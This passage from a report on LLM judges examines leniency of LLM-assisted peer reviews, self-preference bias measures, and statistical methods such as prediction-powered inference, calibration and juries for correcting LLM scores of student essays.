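LLM-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. Research areas could have caused this, if some have both more LLM use and different typical ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore fitted a regression for the rating Y of paper i by reviewer j:

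Yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Xᵢ + β₂Tᵢⱼ + β₃XᵢTᵢⱼ + γZᵢ + εᵢⱼ

X is 1 if the paper is LLM-assisted and 0 if not, T is the same for the review, Z is the research area, and ε is the error term. The product XT equals 1 only when both the paper and the review are LLM-assisted, so β₃ measures the extra leniency of LLM-assisted reviews towards LLM-assisted papers.

This is an offset gap if we treat LLM-assisted reviewers as the judge and the other reviewers as the raters. The raters' preference for LLM-assisted papers is β₁, which was −0.962. The judge's preference is β₁ + β₃, and β₃ was 0.376 (95% interval 0.221 to 0.532). Both groups preferred human papers, the raters by 0.96 points and the LLM-assisted reviewers by 0.59.

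The regression still compares different papers. Within a research area, the LLM-assisted papers that got LLM-assisted reviews may have been better than the rest. To avoid this problem, Sharma and colleagues took 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average LLM-assisted rating.

The difference averaged 0.340 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 for human papers. The extra leniency was only 0.096 points, about a quarter of the regression's estimate of 0.376, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.058. A two-tailed test, which would also allow for extra harshness, would give roughly 0.12. Treating the result as a test of averages gives a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.22. A small preference remains possible, but one as large as the regression's estimate is unlikely.

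### Leniency towards weak papers

Sharma and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to paper quality. They set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of quality and compared the other reviews. For papers rated 3 or lower in that review, ratings in LLM-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human ones. For better papers, the difference was close to zero. The lower-rated group contained 52% of the LLM-assisted papers in this comparison but only 28% of the human-written papers.

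If LLM-assisted reviews are 0.4 to 0.5 points more lenient towards every weak paper, whether or not an LLM helped write it, then the 24-percentage-point higher share of weak papers among LLM-assisted papers would raise the average leniency towards that group by about 0.10 to 0.12 points. That is enough to account for the within-paper difference of 0.096 but not the regression's 0.376, most of which seems to come from other differences between papers.

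The researchers also repeated the regression on accepted papers, few of which are weak, and found no significant effect. The next table compares this result with those from the other conferences, whose public records contain mostly accepted papers.

| Papers | Extra leniency (β₃) | 95% interval | Pairs with both LLM-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024–2025, all | 0.376 | 0.221 to 0.532 | 685 |
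| ICLR 2024–2025, accepted | 0.134 | −0.120 to 0.387 | 164 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.281 | −0.139 to 0.701 | 58 |
| NeurIPS 2025 (scale of 1–6) | 0.183 | 0.017 to 0.348 | 107 |
| ICML 2025 (scale of 1–5) | 0.085 | −0.107 to 0.278 | 110 |

The result for accepted ICLR papers is weak evidence against a preference, because its interval includes 0.376 as well as zero. Acceptance also depends on the ratings, so comparing ratings only among accepted papers can distort the comparison. All five estimates are positive, and the one for NeurIPS 2025 is significant.

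Separate regressions at ICLR also found extra leniency of about 0.5 points for papers of middling quality, and leniency towards weak papers does not easily explain this. However, Sharma and colleagues found no significant effect in any of the four quality groups when they compared reviews of the same paper. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 65 or 66 LLM-assisted papers in each of the two middle groups. A single review is also a noisy measure of quality, so papers in the same group may still have differed in quality.

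Bias among the human reviewers is another possible explanation. If they marked papers down because they disliked the vocabulary that LLMs use, the LLM-assisted reviewers would seem lenient just because they didn't mark papers down for it. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it uses human ratings as the standard.

The within-paper comparison is the strongest of these tests, and its result is consistent with at most a small preference. This does not contradict Li and colleagues' findings, because their reviewers were LLMs working without human help and their papers were entirely machine-written.

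### Reviews without a human

To see how an LLM reviews on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the same conferences. Among 540 ICLR papers from 2025, GPT-4o rated LLM-assisted papers 2.25 points above the average human rating and human-written papers 1.62 points above it. The 0.625-point difference was significant and much larger than the 0.096-point difference for human reviewers with LLM help.

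However, GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, which raises the scores of weak papers most, whether or not an LLM helped write them. The LLM-assisted papers were weaker on average, so they gained more. Among accepted ICLR papers, GPT-4o's extra leniency toward LLM-assisted papers was −0.04 points, and it was also close to zero at NeurIPS and ICML.

The offset gap in such a case is real, and it would put strong human papers at a disadvantage against weak LLM-assisted ones. But hiding or changing the wording would not remove the gap, because the wording does not cause it.

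Not all newer LLM reviewers score papers higher than humans do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLMs on 898 papers and found that they tended to overrate the weaker ones. On ICLR 2025 papers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.81 points above the human average, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 points below it. About three-quarters of these papers had been accepted, so a judge that avoids high scores would rate this sample too low on average even if it overrated the weak papers. GPT-5.4's lower average therefore does not show that it is strict with weak papers.

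### Comparing self-preference with a gold judgment

Studies of self-preference face the same problem, since a strong model's own answers are often better. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.520 in Wataoka and colleagues' study, but their counts also allow a simpler comparison. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of 2,238 pairs (89.9%), while people chose GPT-4's answer in 87.6%. By this measure, its self-preference was only 2.3 percentage points.

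The two results differ because the 0.520 also reflects how well a judge identifies the few pairs where people preferred the other answer to GPT-4's. A judge that chose GPT-4's answer in a random 87.6% of pairs would match people's overall rate. But it would also choose GPT-4's answer in about 87.6% of those few pairs, so its bias would be 0.876 − 0.124 = 0.752.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, developed a similar comparison for data without human votes. They model a judge's score for an answer as its quality plus a bias towards the judge's own answers. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the bias, the judge chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry loss. An unbiased "gold" judge would choose it with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average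 difference:

DBG = mean of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

For example, if δ = 1 and b = 0.5, the judge chooses its own answer 82% of the time and the gold judge chooses it 73% of the time, so the DBG score is about 9 percentage points. If δ = 3, the same bias adds only 2 points, because the judge's answer would nearly always win anyway. GPT-4's score of 2.3 points therefore doesn't show on its own that its bias is small. If every pair had been equally one-sided, that score would imply a bias that makes GPT-4 choose its own answer about 56% of the time when the two answers are equally good.

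Chen and colleagues formed the gold judgment by combining the verdicts of three LLMs that were not under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Under this judgment, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers beat those of Llama 3.1 70B in 54.5% of comparisons. Qwen chose its own answers in 52.3%, so it slightly underrated them, although that figure alone would look like slight self-preference.

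Small models still showed a large bias under this control, while most larger ones showed little. The DBG score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 for the 14B version. Style also affected the score. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same attractive style, the score of the base Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

However, the gold judgment also comes from LLMs. On 100 items, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The overall win rates were close, at 66% for the gold judgment and 63% for people, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. If the gold judges share a preference with the judge under test, the subtraction will remove that preference along with the effect of quality.

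### Replacing the judge's own answer

A judge may choose its own bad answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right, especially when it has just failed the same question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's answer with one from a proxy, another model that also failed the question.

The test starts with a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. Let s be the probability that the judge nevertheless prefers the worse answer. The researchers measure s once with the judge's own answer and once with the proxy's, keeping the reference answer the same. Self-preference is then

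Δs = s(own answer) − s(proxy's answer)

If the judge prefers its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the proxy's wrong answer 45% of the time, only 5 percentage points are self-preference. The other 45 are poor judgment that would have favored a wrong answer from any author.

Across 37,448 pairs, poor judgment of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. After accounting for it, about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The share varied widely, as these examples show.

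| Judge | Task | Preference for own worse answer | Excess over the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

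The largest remaining effects are not negligible, and some occur in the larger models, whereas Chen and colleagues found that larger models have less self-preference. The measures also differ, since the DBG score averages over all answers, while the proxy test covers only answers that should lose, which are less common for a strong model.

Roytburg and colleagues also found that a judge was about as uncertain when assessing its own failed answers as when assessing a proxy's. This fits their explanation that hard questions, rather than authorship, cause many of the errors.

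The control depends on the two failed answers being equally bad. That assumption is easier to defend for a mathematics problem, where both answers are wrong, than for an open-ended instruction, where one losing answer may be much better than another. In the open-ended tasks, LLMs also decided which answers lost. A difference in quality between the judge's answer and the proxy's could therefore raise or lower the measured excess.

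Neither the gold judgment nor the proxy test measures a preference for machine text over human text, so a judge could pass the proxy test perfectly and still underrate every human-written essay. The judge's answer and the proxy's answer both come from LLMs, so a bias in favour of all machine prose would raise both probabilities and largely cancel out.

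## Checking and correcting a judge for human writing

A school can check how well a judge scores its pupils' essays by having people rate a sample of them. It needs its own sample because published results can't show how well the judge will do on those essays. The school can also use these ratings to correct the judge's average score and, under stronger assumptions, its scores for individual texts.

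### Testing a judge on a sample

The sample should come from the texts the judge will score. It should be random within each genre and group of writers, because a judge that handles reports well may misjudge diaries, as the Korean student study suggested. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends at least 30 human-rated texts for each group being compared and treats 15 as the minimum. A school with three genres and two groups of writers would need at least 180 rated texts to meet the recommendation.

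Anyone adjusting the judge's prompt should use different essays from those used to measure its errors. Rewording the prompt after looking at even a few disagreements fits the judge to the essays they came from, so its errors will look smaller on those essays than on others.

Several people should then rate each text without seeing the judge's score. Averaging their ratings reduces the effect of one person's taste, and comparing them shows how much the raters agree. If agreement is poor, Arawjo advises against using an LLM judge at all, because statistical correction can't create a standard the raters don't share.

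The next step is to estimate the source offset and the within-source agreement, each with a confidence interval. If s is the standard deviation of J − Q and n is the number of rated texts, the 95% margin of error for the offset is about 1.96 × s / √n. The table uses s = 0.8 points.

| Rated essays | Margin for the offset |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.29 |
| 50 | ±0.22 |
| 200 | ±0.11 |
| 1,000 | ±0.05 |

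Agreement is also hard to measure with few essays. When Rangel and Davalos tested models on 50 essays, the intervals for weighted kappa typically extended 0.18 in each direction. With an interval that wide, a judge with a measured kappa of 0.65 could have a true kappa anywhere from 0.47 to 0.83, or from poor to excellent. The school should also report how much the human ratings vary, because a narrow range of ratings can lower a correlation.

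Kucia and colleagues measured how many essays it takes to detect an offset. They added five essays at a time until the 95% interval for the offset excluded zero. For learners' essays in ELLIPSE, the median was five essays. For Llama 3.1 70B on American school essays, where the offset was only −0.05 with a full rubric, it took 515 essays in one part of the dataset and 1,460 in the other. (The formula above gives about 980 for an offset of that size.)

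Five essays may be enough to show that a judge is too harsh on grammar, but not to correct the judge's scores, because the margin of error would be about ±0.7 points. Checking the interval repeatedly and stopping as soon as it excludes zero raises the false-alarm rate above the 5% expected from a single check.

The school should then examine the errors by criterion, score level and essay length. In Rangel and Davalos's sample of 1,000 essays, 36 were scored at least two points away from the human score by two-thirds or more of the models. The models underrated 24 of these essays, which had a median length of 674 words, and overrated 12, which had a median of 236. Reading such essays can show whether the judge missed something or the raters rewarded length. The school can also test for a criterion mismatch by rewriting some essays, as with the chatty letter in the first section.

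A school that marks only pupils' work can stop there, but a competition that accepts both human and machine stories needs to repeat the procedure on machine text, with the same raters and rubric, to estimate the offset gap. With 200 rated texts from each source and s = 0.8, the margin for the gap is √(0.11² + 0.11²), or about 0.16 points.

### Correcting the average score

Suppose an education authority wants to know the average quality of 5,000 student essays but can pay people to rate only 200. It could use the judge's scores for all 5,000 and correct them with the human ratings. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI) because it treats the judge's scores as predictions of the ratings people would give. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents PPI as a way to measure a judge's bias instead of building a better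 judge.

For N texts, of which people have rated n, the corrected mean is

(1/N) × Σ Jᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (Qⱼ − Jⱼ)

where the first sum covers all the texts and the second only the rated ones. The second term is the source offset with its sign reversed, so the formula subtracts the judge's average error from its average score.

Suppose the judge gives the 5,000 essays an average score of 3.6. The authority has two possible sets of ratings, one for 200 model outputs and one for 200 of the student essays.

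| Rated texts | Judge's offset | Corrected mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 model outputs | +0.4 | 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 | 3.09 to 3.31 |
| 200 student essays | −0.1 | 3.6 + 0.1 = 3.7 | 3.59 to 3.81 |

The differences between ratings and judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 in both sets, which gives a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.8 / √200, or about 0.11. (With 5,000 essays, uncertainty in the judge's own average adds almost nothing.) Only the student essays give a valid correction. The interval based on model outputs is just as narrow, but it lies entirely below the one based on student essays, and its center is further from the correct estimate than the uncorrected 3.6 is. Rating more model outputs would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

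The judge saves a little rating work in this example. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, roughly as in the American school essays, averaging the 200 ratings without a judge would give a margin of 0.14. Using the judge reduces the margin to 0.11, which would otherwise take about 100 more ratings.

Arawjo gives a general formula for this benefit, using a version of PPI that relies less on the judge when its scores are less informative. If ρ is the correlation between the judge and the human ratings, the n ratings are worth

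n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

ratings without a judge. With 30 rated texts out of 300 and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 47. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge when it is below 0.2, because the benefit is then negligible.

### When the ratings come from other texts

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, the PPI estimate is correct on average for any sample sizes. This result requires the judge's average error to be the same on the rated texts as on the unrated ones. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), bias corrections can fail when the rated and unrated texts come from different distributions.

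An offset correction can fail even if the judge treats human and machine text alike. If a judge scores essays too close together, its offset depends on the class's average, as in an earlier example, so an offset measured on one class would be wrong for a stronger one. Measuring the offset on a random sample of the texts to be scored avoids both this problem and the difference between sources.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a test of whether an old correction still works when a language model begins to write different kinds of answers. The evaluator applies the correction to some newly rated texts and checks whether the remaining errors average zero. If they don't, the evaluator should measure the correction again or make no claim about the average level.

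The same test would work for student essays. In the example, subtracting 0.4 from the judge's scores would leave the student essays' scores 0.5 points too low on average. Thirty rated essays would probably be enough to reveal an error of that size, since the margin is 0.29.

### A test on student essays

Arawjo applied PPI to human writing, using 860 ELLIPSE essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between the topics (p = 0.47). The judge's score was the average of six LLMs' scores. On a random sample of 30 rated essays per topic, its weighted kappa with the human ratings was 0.66, which many researchers would consider good enough.

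Yet a standard statistical test on the judge's raw scores showed a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002). The LLMs had scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. With PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of rated essays, and the corrected test gave a false positive in 5.0% of them, the rate it was designed to have.

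Comparing only the 120 human-rated essays would also have avoided the mistake, so the experiment shows that PPI can remove a false difference, but not that it helps to find a real one. In Arawjo's simulations, PPI was on average about nine percentage points more likely than an analysis of the human ratings alone to detect real differences among three groups.

The simulations also showed that a high kappa does not prevent false findings. With scores on a rating scale, tests on the judge's raw scores gave the most false findings when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, a small offset between two groups is easier to detect and can be mistaken for a real difference.

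### Why the ranking stays the same

In the 5,000-essay example, PPI amounts to adding 0.1 to every score. If the judge gave two essays 3.4 and 3.1, they become 3.5 and 3.2, even if human raters would rank them in the opposite order. The correction would therefore fix Judge A from the first section but not Judge B.

The correction hardly helps individual pupils either. It reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error on one essay from √(0.8² + 0.1²), or 0.81 points, to 0.80.

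An average offset can also hide errors that differ between types of essay. Suppose the judge is right on average about formal essays but scores informal ones 0.5 points too low, and a fifth of the essays are informal. The overall offset is then −0.1. Adding 0.1 to every score leaves the informal essays 0.4 points too low and makes the formal ones 0.1 too high.

The school could estimate a separate offset for each style. This would change how formal essays rank against informal ones, but not the ranking within each style. The separate offsets would also be less precise, since a random sample of 200 essays would contain only about 40 informal ones, and the margin for their offset would be ±0.25. Correcting by writer group also raises a fairness problem, because two identical essays could get different marks if the school added points for pupils with a particular first language.

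### Fitting scores to the human scale

Rangel and Davalos used human ratings to correct individual essay scores, aiming to undo their bunching in the middle of the scale. They first gave each essay a continuous score, such as the average of three LLMs' scores, then used a small set of human-rated essays to choose five cut-points that divide this score into the marks 1 to 6. The table shows weighted kappa on the remaining essays after calibration with 100 human-rated ones.

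| Basis of the mark | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Best single LLM, uncorrected | 0.575 |
| Best single LLM, with cut-points | 0.538 |
| Mean of the three best LLMs, with cut-points | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone, with cut-points | 0.688 |
| The three LLMs and length, with cut-points | 0.758 |

The combined method slightly exceeded the agreement between human raters (0.745), and it reached 0.716 with only 25 rated essays. It also used the ends of the scale much more, giving a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that human raters had scored that high, compared with 9% for the best single LLM.

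But cut-points can't reverse the order of two essays. They can only move the boundaries between marks. The change in ranking came from adding length, and the size of that effect is a problem. In one of the fits, the continuous score was

−6.91 + 0.57 × (mean LLM score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

Doubling an essay's length adds 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96 points, while an extra point from all three LLMs adds only 0.57. A pupil who knew this could gain more by padding an essay than by improving it. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in decisions that matter to pupils, and recommend reporting how well length alone performs so that readers can see how much an LLM adds. The high kappa shows that the method imitates these raters well, including their preference for longer essays.

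The correction mostly carried over to new essay questions. When the researchers fitted it on six questions and applied it to a seventh, kappa averaged 0.74. But on the question with the longest essays, the corrected LLM did worse than the uncorrected one, because length and marks were related differently there.

### Modelling the gap between judge and raters

A more general approach is to estimate which features of a text make the judge's score differ from the human one. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that every text has an underlying human score, Zʰ, and that the judge's underlying score is

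Zˡ = β × Zʰ + γ × X

Here X is a set of measurable features, such as length or tone, γ is the extra weight the judge gives each feature, and β allows for different scales. The method calculates Zˡ from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score, then uses a set of human ratings to estimate β and γ. The corrected score is (Zˡ − γX) / β.

Unlike PPI, this correction can change the ranking. If β = 1 and informality has a γ of −0.8, a formal essay with a Zˡ of 1.5 keeps that score, while an informal one with a Zˡ of 1.2 rises to 2.0 and ranks above it.

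Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with six judges on chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena and model responses from BigGen Bench. Scores corrected using 20 to 320 human ratings predicted people's judgments better than the raw scores did. These tests left out the features X, and the researchers report that most of the benefit came without them. The improvement is therefore better evidence for adjusting a judge's scale than for removing particular biases.

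With larger samples, they also estimated γ. All six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did, as Rangel and Davalos found with student essays. In Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less weight to creativity and more to bold text than people did. These are correlations, so changing an answer's length or layout may not change the gap by the estimated amount.

For essays, X could include misspellings, slang or perplexity, so the method would be a natural way to address the biases described in earlier sections. But Maia Polo and colleagues did not test it on human writing. A school would probably need hundreds of rated essays to estimate several such effects. The corrected judge would also share any biases the raters have, such as overvaluing length.

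*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) addresses the case where nobody knows in advance which texts the judge treats unfairly. Its method, CaLLM, adjusts a judge's verdicts so that its confidence matches its accuracy within many overlapping groups of texts at once. The adjustment reduced errors both for groups the researchers had specified and for groups they hadn't. They tested it on pairwise preference benchmarks, so the results don't show whether it would correct rubric scores for essays.

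### Juries of several judges

Averaging the scores of several LLM judges (a "jury") reduces errors that differ from one LLM to the next but not errors they share. Suppose that each judge's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.6 points and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. One judge then has a typical error of √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.78 points. Averaging nine judges reduces this to √(0.6² + 0.5²/9), or 0.62, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.6.

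Rangel and Davalos found no benefit from juries on student essays when they used raw scores. The best LLM alone had a weighted kappa of 0.604, compared with 0.594 for the median score of the best three and 0.535 for the median of 17 models. All the models bunched their scores in the middle of the scale, so combining them could not recover the high and low scores. A jury did help after calibration (0.621 compared with 0.538 in the table). One LLM's whole-number scores leave few places to put the cut-points, while an average of three has more distinct values.

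The members of a jury can also vary with the text. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate program for each of ten LLMs to predict how likely that LLM is to score a given text close to the human rating. The programs use features such as the text's length, readability, vocabulary and topic. The LLMs with the highest predictions form the jury, and the final score is the average of their scores, weighted by those predictions. If three judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and give scores of 4, 3 and 2, the final score is (0.9 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 × 2) / 2.0 = 3.2.

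The researchers tested this jury on summaries and on answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. The table shows the Kendall correlation with human ratings of whether the documents supported those answers.

| Method | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Jury chosen for each text | 0.68 |
| All ten LLMs, fixed weights fitted to human ratings | 0.65 |
| Best single LLM | 0.63 |
| Simple average of all ten LLMs | 0.58 |

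The advantage over fixed weights is small here, though it was larger on some other datasets. The tests included no student writing, and Li and colleagues found that the reliability predictions carried over only partly to subjects missing from the training data. A program trained on summaries might therefore choose the wrong judges for essays. Even one trained on essays could not help with a bias that every available judge shares, such as a tendency to mark down slang.

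### Prompts and rubrics

Changing the prompt takes less work than any of these methods, but the results vary. In JUDGE-BENCH, adding examples, rewording the prompt and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably improve results. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, judges marked down informal essays despite an instruction to ignore style.

The best results on human writing come from Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*. They used one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score 1,500 stories by American pupils in grades 6 to 8 on a scale of 0 to 4. All the prompts contained the task and the rubric. Half were also structured according to evidence-centred design, a method of building tests in which the designer states what a score should mean and which features of the work count as evidence for it. The table shows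 the agreement between the model's scores and the human scores, measured by weighted kappa.

| Prompt | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.639 |
| Plain, with examples | 0.700 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| Plain, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Structured | 0.679 | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| Structured, with examples | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.886 |
| Structured, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.654 | 0.622 | 0.671 |

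The most successful prompt included one pupil-written story for each score, with an analysis of the evidence and the reason for the score. It also told the model to check whether something other than writing skill, such as length, copying or language errors, could explain what it observed. This instruction was a direct attempt to prevent criterion mismatch, but its separate effect is unknown because the prompt changed several things at once, and Xiong and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a better choice of examples.

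Step-by-step reasoning made the scores bunch together more. With the plain version, the model gave about 59% of the stories a 2, compared with 20% for the human raters. Even with the best prompt, the model agreed with the raters less than they agreed with each other, which was between 0.94 and 0.96.

The task mattered at least as much as the prompt. Given only a rubric, GPT-OSS-120B had a kappa of about 0.63 on these stories but 0.317 on the argumentative essays in Rangel and Davalos's study. A school can't assume that a prompt that works well for one assignment will work for another.

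A detailed rubric can help or harm, depending on how many scores the judge gives. Kucia and colleagues found that the full rubric raised Llama 3.1 70B's kappa from 0.533 to 0.601 and its exact agreement rate from 17% to 47% when the model gave American school essays a single overall score. When the model scored six traits of learners' essays, the full rubric lowered its average kappa from 0.321 to 0.235.

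Dividing the judgment into smaller questions may reduce some biases. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), LLMs compared answers of nearly equal quality, first with one overall verdict and then separately on each of several criteria. The separate comparisons reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. All the answers came from models, and two other LLMs had decided which were equal in quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate comparisons would make a judge fairer to human writers.

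Changing the prompt also makes earlier measurements of the judge out of date. In Kucia and colleagues' test, switching to the full rubric changed Llama's offset on school essays from −0.39 to −0.05. A school that kept adding 0.39 points to the new scores would mark its pupils about a third of a point too high. It should therefore choose the prompt first, measure the offset on fresh essays, and measure it again whenever the prompt or the model changes.
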